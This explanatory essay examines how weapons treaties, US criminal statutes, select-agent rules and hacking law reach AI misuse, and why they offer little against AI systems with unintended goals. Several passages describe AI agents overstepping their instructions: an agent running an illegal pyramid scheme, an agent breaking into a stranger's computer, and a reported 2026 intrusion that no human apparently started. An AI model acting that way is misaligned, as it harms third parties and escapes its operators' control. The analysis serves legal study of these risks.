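# How weapons, export-control and computer-crime law apply to AI misuse, and why AI systems with unintended goals have no equivalent

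## What an existing law needs before it can reach AI misuse

Governments regulated dangerous technology long before capable AI systems existed. Treaties and national statutes prohibit biological and chemical weapons. Export-control rules require a licence before certain equipment and know-how leave a country, and computer-crime statutes punish people who break into other people's computers. When lawmakers began to write about AI, they used these older rules to describe what an AI system must not help a person do. Deliberately using an AI system to cause this kind of harm is usually called misuse.

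AI systems can also do harm that nobody asked for. A system may pursue aims that neither its developer nor its user gave it or wanted. Researchers call this misalignment; "unintended goals" is the plainer phrase. One line of argument holds that the law has plenty to work with on misuse and almost nothing on unintended goals. It rests on four premises:

1. Existing law already bans certain ends, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a stranger's computer.
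2. One can describe an AI system's help toward such an end as a contribution to it.
3. People who write AI rules therefore inherit definitions, agencies and penalties.
4. No law defines a wrong that a system with unintended goals commits.

If all four conditions hold, legislators can address AI help with nerve agents by amending an existing law, but they would have to write a new law to address AI systems with unintended goals.

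### Who makes the argument

On existing bans, *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a forum essay, points to societies' long experience of stopping people from hurting each other with blades, guns, and chemical, nuclear or biological means. It also claims that a fix for harmful acts commanded by an adversary would almost certainly fix harmful acts the user never intended. That may be right as engineering, since a model that refuses to hack for a criminal might also be less prone to hack unprompted. But the claim doesn't hold for criminal law, which works by threatening the adversary with prison and so has no effect when there is no adversary.

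In April 2023 the heads of several US federal agencies declared that their existing powers cover AI, and Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, added that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the looming problem of criminal scienter* recounts both statements and generally agrees, but doubts that criminal law will cope, because so much of it depends on a guilty state of mind. The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* argues that current frameworks, with modest adjustments, can largely handle AI harms that extend old ones. Its example is deepfakes, not weapons, and it treats privacy as a partial exception because AI changes the nature of that problem. So how much existing law a rule-maker can reuse depends on how closely the new harm resembles the old one.

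*AI regulation is unsafe*, an essay that opposes government control of both misuse and misalignment, draws the bluntest contrast between them. It says that regulating misuse is like regulating any other technology, whereas regulating misalignment is outside the range of policies that any government would consider. Later developments count against the second claim. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, list a Californian statute (Senate Bill 53), a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, all of which address loss of control and put obligations on developers. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) adds a Chinese governance framework to the list. The fourth premise therefore holds only in its narrow wording. A rule can require a developer to prepare for a danger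 without defining any wrong that occurs when the danger arrives.

Other writers support that narrow version. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports, from earlier work by the policy scholar Araz Taeihagh, that risk-based regulation mainly targets foreseeable misuse and safety failures rather than systemic misalignment. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, makes the similar point that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Some of the gap may exist because the subject is so new. Arbel (2024) presented an article as among the first works of legal scholarship on the alignment problem.

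*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives the fullest treatment, working mainly with English criminal law. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent (a system that carries out a task through many steps, using tools such as a browser) to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through the job platform Fiverr to carry it out. The user never intended a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the agent is not a legal person. Krook concludes that nobody is liable unless one of the people hired knew what was going on. By contrast, Krook finds it straightforward that a user who asks the agent to help rob a bank is guilty, because that user acted and intended the crime.

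Krook works through five such scenarios and considers four parties in each (user, agent, developer, hired helper), which makes twenty outcomes. In one, the party is clearly liable. In ten, liability depends on what the party knew or intended, or on how careless it was. In the other nine, the party is not liable, but five of these are the AI agent itself, which nobody expected to be convicted, so the count makes the problem look worse than it is. Krook also treats developers unevenly. In the bank robbery, he allows that a developer might be criminally negligent if its own tests had revealed the danger and it built in no safeguards. He does not raise this possibility in the pyramid scheme, although tests can also reveal that an agent oversteps its instructions.

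### Misuse, unintended goals and uplift

Misuse requires a person with a harmful purpose, but an unintended goal can arise from ordinary training without anyone intending harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey of the field, describes one route, "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system follows an objective correctly in its training environment but applies it in unintended ways elsewhere. Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot to bring parcels to the exit, and in every training building the exit has a green door. In a new building, the robot may carry the parcels to a broom cupboard with a green door, even though nobody told it to look for green doors.

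Whether "goal" is the right word is open to dispute. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that AI systems have shown misaligned goals "insofar as they can be said to have goals at all". For legal purposes, it is enough to say that a system has an unintended goal when it works steadily toward a result that no responsible person asked for.

An unintended goal also falls far short of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves that term for scenarios where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, and distinguishes these from the unwanted behaviour of current systems. Stix and colleagues use a wider scale, from "deviation" (harm that people can contain cheaply) through "bounded" loss of control to a "strict" form that is permanent. A robot that an engineer switches off after ten minutes would be a "deviation"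 at most.

Misuse and unintended goals can occur together. Somebody might instruct a system to undermine human control, in which case loss of control begins as misuse. Or a criminal's AI agent might also commit an unrelated crime that the criminal neither intended nor foresaw. Krook concludes that the criminal would escape liability for the extra crime, even though the criminal's prompt led to it.

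Uplift measures how much an AI system adds to what a person could do with other available means. If a student could already get most of the way through a procedure with a textbook and a search engine, a model that repeats the textbook adds little, even if its answer looks alarming. A model that identifies why the student's third attempt failed may add a lot. The term comes from safety testing. Older legal terms such as "assistance" and "contribution" do not always require measuring how much difference the help made.

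### The ladder of mental elements

Most crimes require both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element or *mens rea*, according to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practising lawyers. American law usually classifies states of mind using the scheme in the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute issued in 1962 for legislatures to adopt. Antill, in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, calls the scheme dominant in American criminal law, and New Jersey has enacted it almost word for word. The scheme ranks four states of mind from most to least blameworthy. Strict liability, which requires no guilty mind, comes below them.

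| Mental element | What the prosecutor must prove | A neighbour's greenhouse lies in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (the Code's word is "purposely") | Breaking it was the person's conscious object | He threw a brick at it because he wanted it broken |
| Knowledge | The person was practically certain that it would break | He felled a tree for firewood, knowing it could only land on the glass |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | He saw that the tree might well fall that way and cut anyway |
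| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | He never looked where the tree would fall, though any careful person would have |
| Strict liability | The person's act caused the damage | A local rule fines anyone whose felled tree breaks a neighbour's glass, however careful they were |

Under the Model Penal Code, proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a statute that requires a less culpable one. Where a statute names no mental element, the Code tells courts to require at least recklessness, which H2O, an open casebook for law students, traces to the drafters' hostility to strict liability. According to the text in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, the Code punishes a failure to act only where the offence expressly covers omissions or another law imposes a duty to act. This limit matters when a company is accused of failing to build a safeguard. Many American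 statutes also use the term "willfully", which in fields such as export control can mean that the defendant knew the act was unlawful.

A maker of dangerous things is most exposed to liability for recklessness, and Just Security describes two cases that show its range. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, on the theory that executives knew of the design flaw and disregarded it to save money. The jury acquitted. In California, Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs despite repeated warnings and about thirty incidents in which they threatened people or other dogs or ran out of control. She kept walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building until they killed a neighbour, and a jury convicted her of crimes including second-degree murder, although she hadn't wanted anyone to die. The California Supreme Court later held that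 the murder charge required awareness of endangering another person's life.

Criminal liability for helping someone else commit a crime usually requires more than recklessness. American prosecutors must generally show that the helper acted in order to make the crime succeed. Just Security contrasts the classified-ads site Backpage, whose staff rewrote prostitution advertisements to get them past moderation, with the courier FedEx, which allegedly kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after several official warnings. Courts convicted Backpage officers, but the Justice Department dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial. It is easy to describe an AI company's product as a contribution to a user's crime, but harder to prove that the company wanted the crime to happen.

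The AI system itself has no obvious place on the ladder. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) expects agents to become increasingly capable of acts that would be illegal if a human did them. But liability generally requires both an act and a state of mind, and Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* notes that an AI can act without having any state of mind. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) warns that rules based on intention might shield the use of AI from liability. It would rely instead on objective standards, which are based on how people ought to behave, whatever their state of mind. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) disagrees that the law must abandon intention, and proposes a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as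 intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. If courts did this, the fourth premise would look much less secure.

### Five questions and three cases

LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers, advises them to identify as precisely as they can the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. The same advice works for reading old laws. Five questions bring out what a given treaty, regulation or statute can do about AI:

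1. What does it ban? It might be an end, an act, the possession of an object or a transfer across a border.
2. Whom does it bind? Some instruments bind only states, others only licensed businesses, others everyone.
3. What must the enforcer prove, and in particular which rung of the ladder?
4. Who enforces it, and with what penalties?
5. Does it reach the user, the model's output, the model's weights or the developer? The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it.

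The last question needs a separate answer for each target. A law might punish the person who typed the request but not apply to the model's output or to the company that trained the model.

Three cases show how the questions apply. In Case A, a person asks a model for help with a biological or chemical weapon. The person's purpose is clear, but how far they got and how much the model helped them can vary.

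In Case B, a company publishes the weights of a model able to give such help. The company intends no harm, and no one has been harmed on the day of release. But strangers can now remove the safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* argues that weight release should face a different threshold from access through a company's own servers, because restrictions should depend on how irreversible a step is. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner grants that advanced models could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that only a hard-line strategy of denying access will work.

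In Case C, an agent set a lawful task breaks into a stranger's computer. Neither its operator (the person or company running it) nor its developer asked for the break-in. The case resembles a July 2026 intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) distinguished that intrusion from earlier AI hacking because no malicious human appeared to have started it. Case C is a mild instance of an unintended goal because a person gave the agent its final aim, which was legal, and the only aim nobody gave it was the intermediate one of getting into that particular machine.

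## Treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons by purpose

A government that wants to ban a class of weapon can list forbidden materials or describe a forbidden purpose. A list is easier to apply, but it goes out of date, and many dangerous materials have ordinary uses. Doctors inject tiny doses of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, to treat muscle spasms. Waterworks disinfect water with chlorine, which armies released as a poison gas in the First World War. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and 1993, therefore ban materials according to their purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

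### The text of the biological ban

Alexanian, Berman and colleagues quote the convention's main provisions in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*. Under Article I, each member state agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", if their types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

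An official can often apply this test without a confession, because the quantity of a substance is evidence of its purpose. A hospital pharmacy with a few vials of botulinum toxin passes, since medical treatment explains both the substance and the amount, but a drum of the toxin in a shed fails because no clinic could use that much.

Article I does not mention using biological weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026), a post on a military-law blog, negotiators left this out because they did not want to duplicate the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which already prohibited use in war. Later conferences of the member states declared that Article I also covers use.

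Under Article III, a state must not transfer the banned items "to any recipient whatsoever", and it must not "in any way" assist, encourage or induce another state, a group of states or an international organisation to acquire them. The ban on transfers therefore covers a handover to a terrorist, but neither ban covers advice given to a lone extremist, because advice is not one of the banned items and the extremist is not a state or an international organisation.

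Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each state to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory. Each government chooses its own measures, which range from criminal statutes to the supervision of laboratories. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) traces these measures to Articles I and IV together.

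### Why a 1972 treaty covers an AI-designed agent

Suppose a biologist asks an AI model to design a virus that has never existed in nature, and then makes it in a laboratory. Nobody could have listed that virus in 1972, but Article I still applies to it because the article covers biological agents whatever their origin. The only remaining question is whether a peaceful purpose justifies having it.

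Alexanian and colleagues make the full legal case for interpreting the BWC to cover new technology, although they write about synthetic DNA and RNA rather than AI. International law requires states to interpret a treaty in light of its purpose, and the BWC's preamble declares an intention to "exclude completely the possibility" of biological agents being used as weapons. Leaving out agents made by newer methods would defeat that purpose. The negotiators also knew that a biotechnology revolution was coming, so in Article XII they required periodic reviews that take new science into account. At one such review, the member states declared that Article I applies to developments in the life sciences and in other relevant fields of science, which leaves room for computer science.

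They add that some treaty terms are so broad that the drafters must have expected their meaning to change over time, and "microbial or other biological agents" looks like one of them. They also say that international law generally applies to new technologies unless a treaty excludes them. The International Court of Justice took this approach in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which held that the rules on the use of force cover weapons of every kind.

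The argument works well for an AI-designed agent that somebody has made, but less well for a design that exists only on a hard drive. A strand of synthetic DNA can be a physical component of an organism, and according to a 2022 summary of the members' past understandings, the treaty covers components. A file that describes the strand is neither an agent nor a component of one. A state that commissions such a file for a weapons programme is probably "developing" a weapon, but then the programme breaches the treaty, and the software and the file would matter mainly as evidence.

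Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, thinks this is a serious weakness. He writes that in modern biology the weapon may be "a workflow of data and design tools" spread over several laboratories and contractors, with no single object for an inspector to find. He accepts that states could use the treaty to condemn a malicious product, but says it does not address the earlier steps that make the product possible. He is right that the text does not name those steps, but it covers development as well as possession, so a state can breach it before producing any biological material. It is hard to prove what the early work was for, however, because a vaccine project and a weapons project can look much the same at that stage.

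### The chemical convention has lists as well

The CWC combines a purpose test with the lists and inspections that the BWC lacks. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes, regardless of its origin or method of production. Such a chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

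Alexanian and colleagues quote the provision that ties the treaty's lists, called schedules, to verification. The schedules determine which chemicals states must declare and which sites inspectors visit. A newly invented nerve agent that appears on no schedule is still a chemical weapon if the person who has it means to poison people, but routine inspectors have no particular reason to look for it.

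The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose scientific advisers have already had to consider how the treaty's wording applies to one new technology. Between 2011 and 2013, a working group on the convergence of chemistry and biology examined whether "production by synthesis" included production by living cells. It concluded that the phrase should cover "any process designed for the formation of a chemical substance". The OPCW has since set up a similar working group on AI, which began work in 2025. If that group takes the same approach, the treaty will apply to a molecule proposed by a model as it does to any other, once somebody makes it.

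The CWC also has a wider rule on assistance than the BWC. Its members promise not to help "anyone", including private individuals, do what the treaty forbids.

### How the bans reach individuals

Treaties bind states, so a private person who makes a weapon does not strictly break one. The UN Security Council addressed this in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state, whether or not it has joined the conventions, to adopt and enforce laws that stop non-state actors from developing, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Giordano notes that compliance is uneven and that the resolution was never meant to set rules for running laboratories. Smith and colleagues describe it as adding legal force to the treaty's export controls. The Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries, supplements those controls with lists and guidelines.

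The United States enforces these bans through criminal statutes. Congress passed the biological statute, section 175 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, in 1990, expressly to implement the BWC. The section makes it a crime to "knowingly" develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent "for use as a weapon". It defines that phrase to include having the agent for anything other than a peaceful purpose, so prosecutors don't have to identify a planned attack.

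In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence to the section, which a person commits by knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify in the circumstances. The prosecutor does not have to prove a hostile aim. The offence excludes wild microbes that nobody has collected or cultivated, so it does not apply to a farmer whose soil contains anthrax.

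Section 229, in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011) chapter, uses the CWC's definition of a weapon and makes it illegal to knowingly make, acquire, possess or use one, or "assist or induce, in any way, any person" to do so. The assistance clause in section 175 is narrower, covering only help to "a foreign state or any organization". To prosecute someone who helped a lone bioweapon maker, the government would probably rely on the general federal rule against aiding and abetting.

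A third statute, section 842(p), covers teaching people how to make or use explosives and weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information on the subject "by any means". It applies only if the person doing so intends the information to serve a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) traces the statute to the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Within hours of the bombing, somebody had posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet.

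| Provision | What the person must do | What the prosecutor must prove about the person's mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 175(a) | Make, acquire, possess or transfer a biological agent as a weapon, or help a foreign state or an organisation to do so | Knowledge, with a purpose that is not peaceful | Life |
| Section 175(b) | Possess an agent of a type or in a quantity without a reasonable peaceful justification | Knowledge of the possession | 10 years |
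| Section 229 | Make, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon, or help any person to do so | Knowledge; a toxic chemical is exempt if intended for a permitted purpose | Any term of years (life or death if someone dies) |
| Section 842(p) | Teach or distribute weapon-making information | Intent that it serve a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient intends this | 20 years |

Recklessness does not satisfy the mental element of any of these provisions, so they do not cover a person who consciously takes a large risk of helping a poisoner but does not know of any particular one.

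### A poisoned doorknob

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the chemical statute's purpose test as broadly as it was written. The defendant, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had discovered that her husband had fathered a child with her close friend. She repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend usually noticed the chemicals, and her only injury was a minor burn on the thumb. Federal prosecutors charged the microbiologist under section 229.

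The prosecutors had a good case under the wording of the statute. The Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief summarised the definition of a chemical weapon as a toxic chemical that can cause death or harm, "except where intended" for a purpose such as a peaceful one, and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. But all nine justices agreed that the conviction should be overturned. Six held that Congress had not clearly shown that it wanted a chemical-weapons law to apply to purely local crimes, which state courts normally handle. The other three thought that the text plainly did cover the chemical on the doorknob, and that Congress had no constitutional power to go that far.

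The ruling leaves terrorism, assassination and attacks that could harm many people within section 229. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a neighbour ill will probably face a state charge instead, such as assault or attempted poisoning. The ruling also suggests a limit to evolutionary interpretation. Diplomats may read a broad treaty generously to preserve its purpose, but an American court may read the criminal statute that implements it narrowly, because someone's liberty is at stake and the states have their own criminal law.

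### Case A: a request for help with a weapon

If the person in Case A goes on to make or obtain the material, sections 175 and 229 apply whether the help came from a model or a library book. If the person has only asked questions, the government must prove an attempt, for which federal courts require a substantial step toward the crime. Ordering materials on the model's advice might be enough, but a first vague question almost certainly would not. A conspiracy charge requires an agreement with another person, so an exchange with a model alone would not support one.

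A model's answer is assistance in the everyday sense if it supplies a step the user was missing. The wording of Section 229 fits this best, because it covers help given "in any way" to "any person". But the helper must act knowingly, and when a model answers automatically, no employee of the company knows the conversation is happening. The company may know that some of its users are dangerous without knowing that it is helping this user make a weapon. Aiding and abetting is even harder to prove, because the helper must usually want the crime to succeed.

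Section 842(p) looks better suited to a chatbot because it concerns information. The Congressional Research Service notes that "any person" includes companies, that courts have treated electronic transmission as distribution, and that the statute might extend to advice on where to find ingredients. The knowledge requirement again protects a developer that doesn't know the user's aim.

Another difficulty is that the definition of "crime of violence" has narrowed. In 2003 the Congressional Research Service could define it to include any felony that by its nature carries a substantial risk of force. The Supreme Court struck down that half of the definition as too vague in a 2018 deportation case, and struck down a closely similar clause in a 2019 firearms case. The remaining half requires force, or the threat of it, to be an element of the crime. Instructions for releasing a poison in a crowd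 should still qualify, but instructions for someone who only wants to make an agent and store it might not, because possession involves no force.

So a developer that does not know the user's aim commits none of these offences. But if an automated filter flags a conversation, a reviewer reads that the user wants to poison commuters, and the company leaves the account open, it arguably has that knowledge from then on. This gives companies an incentive not to review conversations, because they will learn less about what their users intend. Courts limit this incentive by treating wilful blindness as knowledge, but wilful blindness requires more than ordinary inattention. The person must have believed that the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

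Congress could lower the mental element, but for information the First Amendment's protection of speech would soon limit how far it could go. Section 842(p) took three Congresses to pass, partly for this reason. The Supreme Court's *Brandenburg* decision allows the government to punish advocacy of crime only when the speaker intends imminent lawbreaking and is likely to bring it about. According to the Congressional Research Service, later cases have been thought to allow more room to punish someone who instructs particular people in a specific offence. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), for example, a federal appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, and few AI companies will make a similar concession.

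### Design without possession

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that shows how early in a project the bans begin to apply. A small company used a model to look for new medicines, and the model normally avoided toxic molecules. For a conference on the security implications of new science, the researchers changed it to favor them. In less than six hours the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold for toxicity. Some were known chemical warfare agents and many others were new, but the researchers made none of them.

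AI has changed a lot since 2022, so the experiment is weak evidence of what today's systems can do, but it is more useful as an example of how the law applies. The researchers possessed no toxic chemical, which rules out every offence based on possession. They had arguably taken a step toward "developing" one, but the purpose test protects them because they wanted to warn governments and their colleagues. The U.S. Code lists research among the peaceful purposes that the chemical statute permits.

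Suppose a terrorist group runs the same search on the same computer and model, and gets the same list, but its purpose is to choose a poison. The group has begun to develop a weapon, or has at least agreed to, so prosecutors could charge conspiracy before anyone bought any equipment. The great strength of a purpose test is that it allows charges this early, but the list of molecules is no more illegal than when the researchers produced it. If the researchers had published it in good faith, a criminal could have copied it, and the researchers would have committed no offence under section 842(p) without the required intent or knowledge.

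Making a molecule also takes much more work than proposing one, and a molecule predicted to be highly toxic may not be. The experiment measured how easily a model could generate candidates, but did not measure how much they would help a poisoner.

### Case B: published weights

The wording of the treaties makes it hard to bring the release of weights in Case B under them by calling the model "equipment". Article I of the BWC covers equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", and a language model is not designed to spray or spread anything. The American chemical statute is narrower still, because *18 U.S.C. § 229F (Definitions)* requires equipment to be "specifically designed for use directly in connection with" the employment of chemical munitions. Software built to guide a drone that releases gas might qualify. A general-purpose model would not, even if it were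 excellent at chemistry, because it is not specifically designed for that use.

Section 842(p) is the more plausible route, because it covers information that pertains to manufacture "in whole or in part", and weights can contain weapon-making information in some form. A company that publishes weights for ordinary commercial reasons does not intend a violent crime, so the government would have to prove knowledge. The clause refers to giving information to a person while "knowing that such person intends" to misuse it. On the natural reading, the company must know this about an identifiable recipient. If a million people download the model, it may be practically certain that at least one of them has terrible intentions, but the company would still not know which one. No American court appears to have applied the clause without that knowledge.

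Case B is therefore lawful under every provision discussed here if the company acts in good faith, but governments can still restrict such releases. Alexanian and colleagues argue that Articles III and IV and Resolution 1540 already oblige states to control access to synthetic DNA, for instance by making suppliers screen their orders. That argument applies only weakly to model weights, even though Article IV requires "any necessary measures" of prevention, because DNA can become part of the weapon, whereas a model only provides information to the weapon's maker, as textbooks also do. States must also respect Article X, which protects the exchange of biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. A government could reasonably cite the BWC as a reason to regulate weights, but it would struggle to show that the BWC requires it to.

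### A ban without inspectors

Critics question relying so heavily on the BWC, because nobody checks whether its members comply. The Lieber Institute describes only two remedies for a suspected violation. Under Article V, states can consult one another, and under Article VI, they can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. Russia used the complaint procedure to make false allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added verification, but the United States blocked it in 2001.

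In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, Richard Guthrie accepts that the treaty lacks institutions and inspections. But he points out that biological weapons did not spread the way many commentators had feared, and gives the BWC much of the credit. That may be too generous, because by the Lieber Institute's account the number of suspected state programmes has been falling since the 1960s, before the treaty existed, and the weapons are so unpredictable that generals may not want them. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* supports a more modest claim for the treaty. It reports that 190 states have joined, and that the treaty's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 confirmed the strength of the norm while showing how hard it is to turn the norm into working institutions.

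The missing inspections matter a great deal if the danger is a secret government programme, but much less in Case A, where police can seize a laptop and a court can convict under national law without any international inspector. People who write AI rules mostly need the treaty for its definition of the wrong, which almost every government has already accepted. A legislator who forbids AI help with biological weapons does not have to argue that such weapons are bad or define them from scratch. But the definition depends on a human purpose, or at least on the lack of a peaceful justification for a physical agent, so it offers little to a legislator worried about an AI system that acts without anyone's hostile purpose.

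At their Ninth Review Conference in 2022, member states set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its seven topics include scientific developments, national implementation and verification. The group must adopt its report by consensus, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), and submit it to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027 or to an earlier special conference. Procedural deadlock prevented agreement at the end of 2025, and CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes only modest progress in February 2026.

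Discussions of the treaty now include AI. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, briefed member states on the subject in February (*Navigating frontier artificial intelligence*, 2026). At the ninth session in August, the group's Brazilian chair cited reports of AI-designed viruses never seen in nature, and warned of a gap between what the technology can do and governments' ability to prevent its misuse. In November, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) also argued that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks. The United States has promoted AI as a verification tool, but Smith and colleagues call such ideas largely untested and in some cases politically contentious.

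By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because the agreement is provisional and no paragraph binds any state until all of them accept the whole report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on a proposed body to review science and technology, but continuing disputes over controls on transfers. Iran and Russia raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Russia says it wants a legally binding protocol with effective verification, a position its foreign minister repeated in remarks carried by Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO*. An Italian ambassador who presided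 over the 2022 conference warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

The group's tenth and last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, 2026). The annual meeting of member states follows on 14 to 16 December and is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference. Even if the delegates adopt the whole report, the treaty will not have inspectors soon, because the August compromise on verification was about which topics future discussions might cover.

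## Lists of dangerous pathogens and the sale of synthetic DNA

It is hard to prevent an attack with a purpose test, because the authorities have to work out what a person intends before they can act. The United States therefore supplements its purpose-based bans with a list of pathogens and toxins, called select agents, that nobody may possess without registering, whatever their intentions.

Congress set up the current system in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people the previous autumn. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the part on human health. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), a branch of the Department of Agriculture, runs the parts on livestock and crops.

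### How the select agent rules work

As of August 2026, the CDC rules in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* have 36 entries for agents that threaten people, such as the Ebola virus and ricin. Eight more, including anthrax and the Nipah virus, are on a list that CDC shares with APHIS because they can also threaten animals. APHIS has its own list of animal diseases, and eCFR's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* contains the parallel rules for plants.

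An agent joins CDC's list when the Secretary of Health and Human Services determines that it could "pose a severe threat to public health and safety". The 2002 Act requires the Secretary to consider how badly the agent harms people, how contagious it is and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. The Secretary must also review the list at least every two years. Listing can still be slow. SARS caused an international epidemic in 2003, but laboratories holding the virus did not have to notify CDC until December 2012. Regulators moved faster in November 2021, when they added hybrids of the COVID-19 virus that contain parts of the SARS virus responsible for its virulence.

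Suppose a private university wants to study the plague bacterium, which is in the strictest tier of the list:

1. The university applies for a certificate of registration and names a "responsible official", who must be physically present on the site and see that someone inspects the relevant rooms every year.
2. The Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment, in practice an FBI background check, of the university, the official and the managers in charge of the work. Each scientist also needs approval before touching the bacterium.
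3. CDC can ask for the security, biosafety and incident plans, and can inspect the laboratory before deciding. The certificate covers one location, named agents and named activities, for at most three years.
4. The university can then obtain the bacterium from another registered laboratory, but CDC or APHIS must authorise the transfer in advance.
5. Government inspectors can arrive without notice and copy the records.

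CDC can refuse an applicant who has no conviction if the background check shows that a federal law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the applicant of a terrorist crime or of working for a foreign power. The Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005) recounts that in 2003 the agencies had to issue provisional registrations because the Attorney General had not finished the background checks.

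The rules don't cover microbes in their natural environment, dead samples or small amounts of some toxins. For example, a researcher may hold up to one milligram of botulinum toxin without registering. But the supplier must record the recipient's identity and the legitimate need they claim, so the rules do take purpose into account to a small extent.

Genetic material can itself be a select agent. The rules cover DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, even if nobody has produced the virus yet. They also cover genetically modified versions of anything on the list, and synthetic genes for the toxic form of a listed toxin if those genes can be made to work in a cell or a test tube.

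### Possession without a purpose

Section 175b makes unauthorised possession of a listed agent a crime. A U.S. House report traces the section to the USA PATRIOT Act, which followed the attacks of September 2001. Under the current U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly possesses a select agent without the required registration faces up to five years in prison. The maximum is ten years for a "restricted person", a category that includes people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, unlawful drug users and members of terrorist organisations. In either case, the prosecutor does not have to prove what the person intended to do with the agent.

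It is also a crime to transfer a select agent to someone the sender "knows or has reasonable cause to believe" is unregistered. "Reasonable cause to believe" is close to a negligence standard, so a supplier who should have realised that the buyer was unregistered can be convicted. This is much easier to prove than the mental state required for any of the weapons offences.

An offence defined by a list also depends on citing that list correctly. The U.S. Code's *Possession by restricted persons* (2011) cited sections 73.4 and 73.5 of the regulations. But by then the main list of human pathogens and toxins was in section 73.3, and section 73.5 contained exemptions, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2007) shows. Because of this numbering mistake, the offence did not cover ricin. A federal judge in Georgia dismissed a ricin charge for this reason in 2018, and Congress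 corrected the reference the following year.

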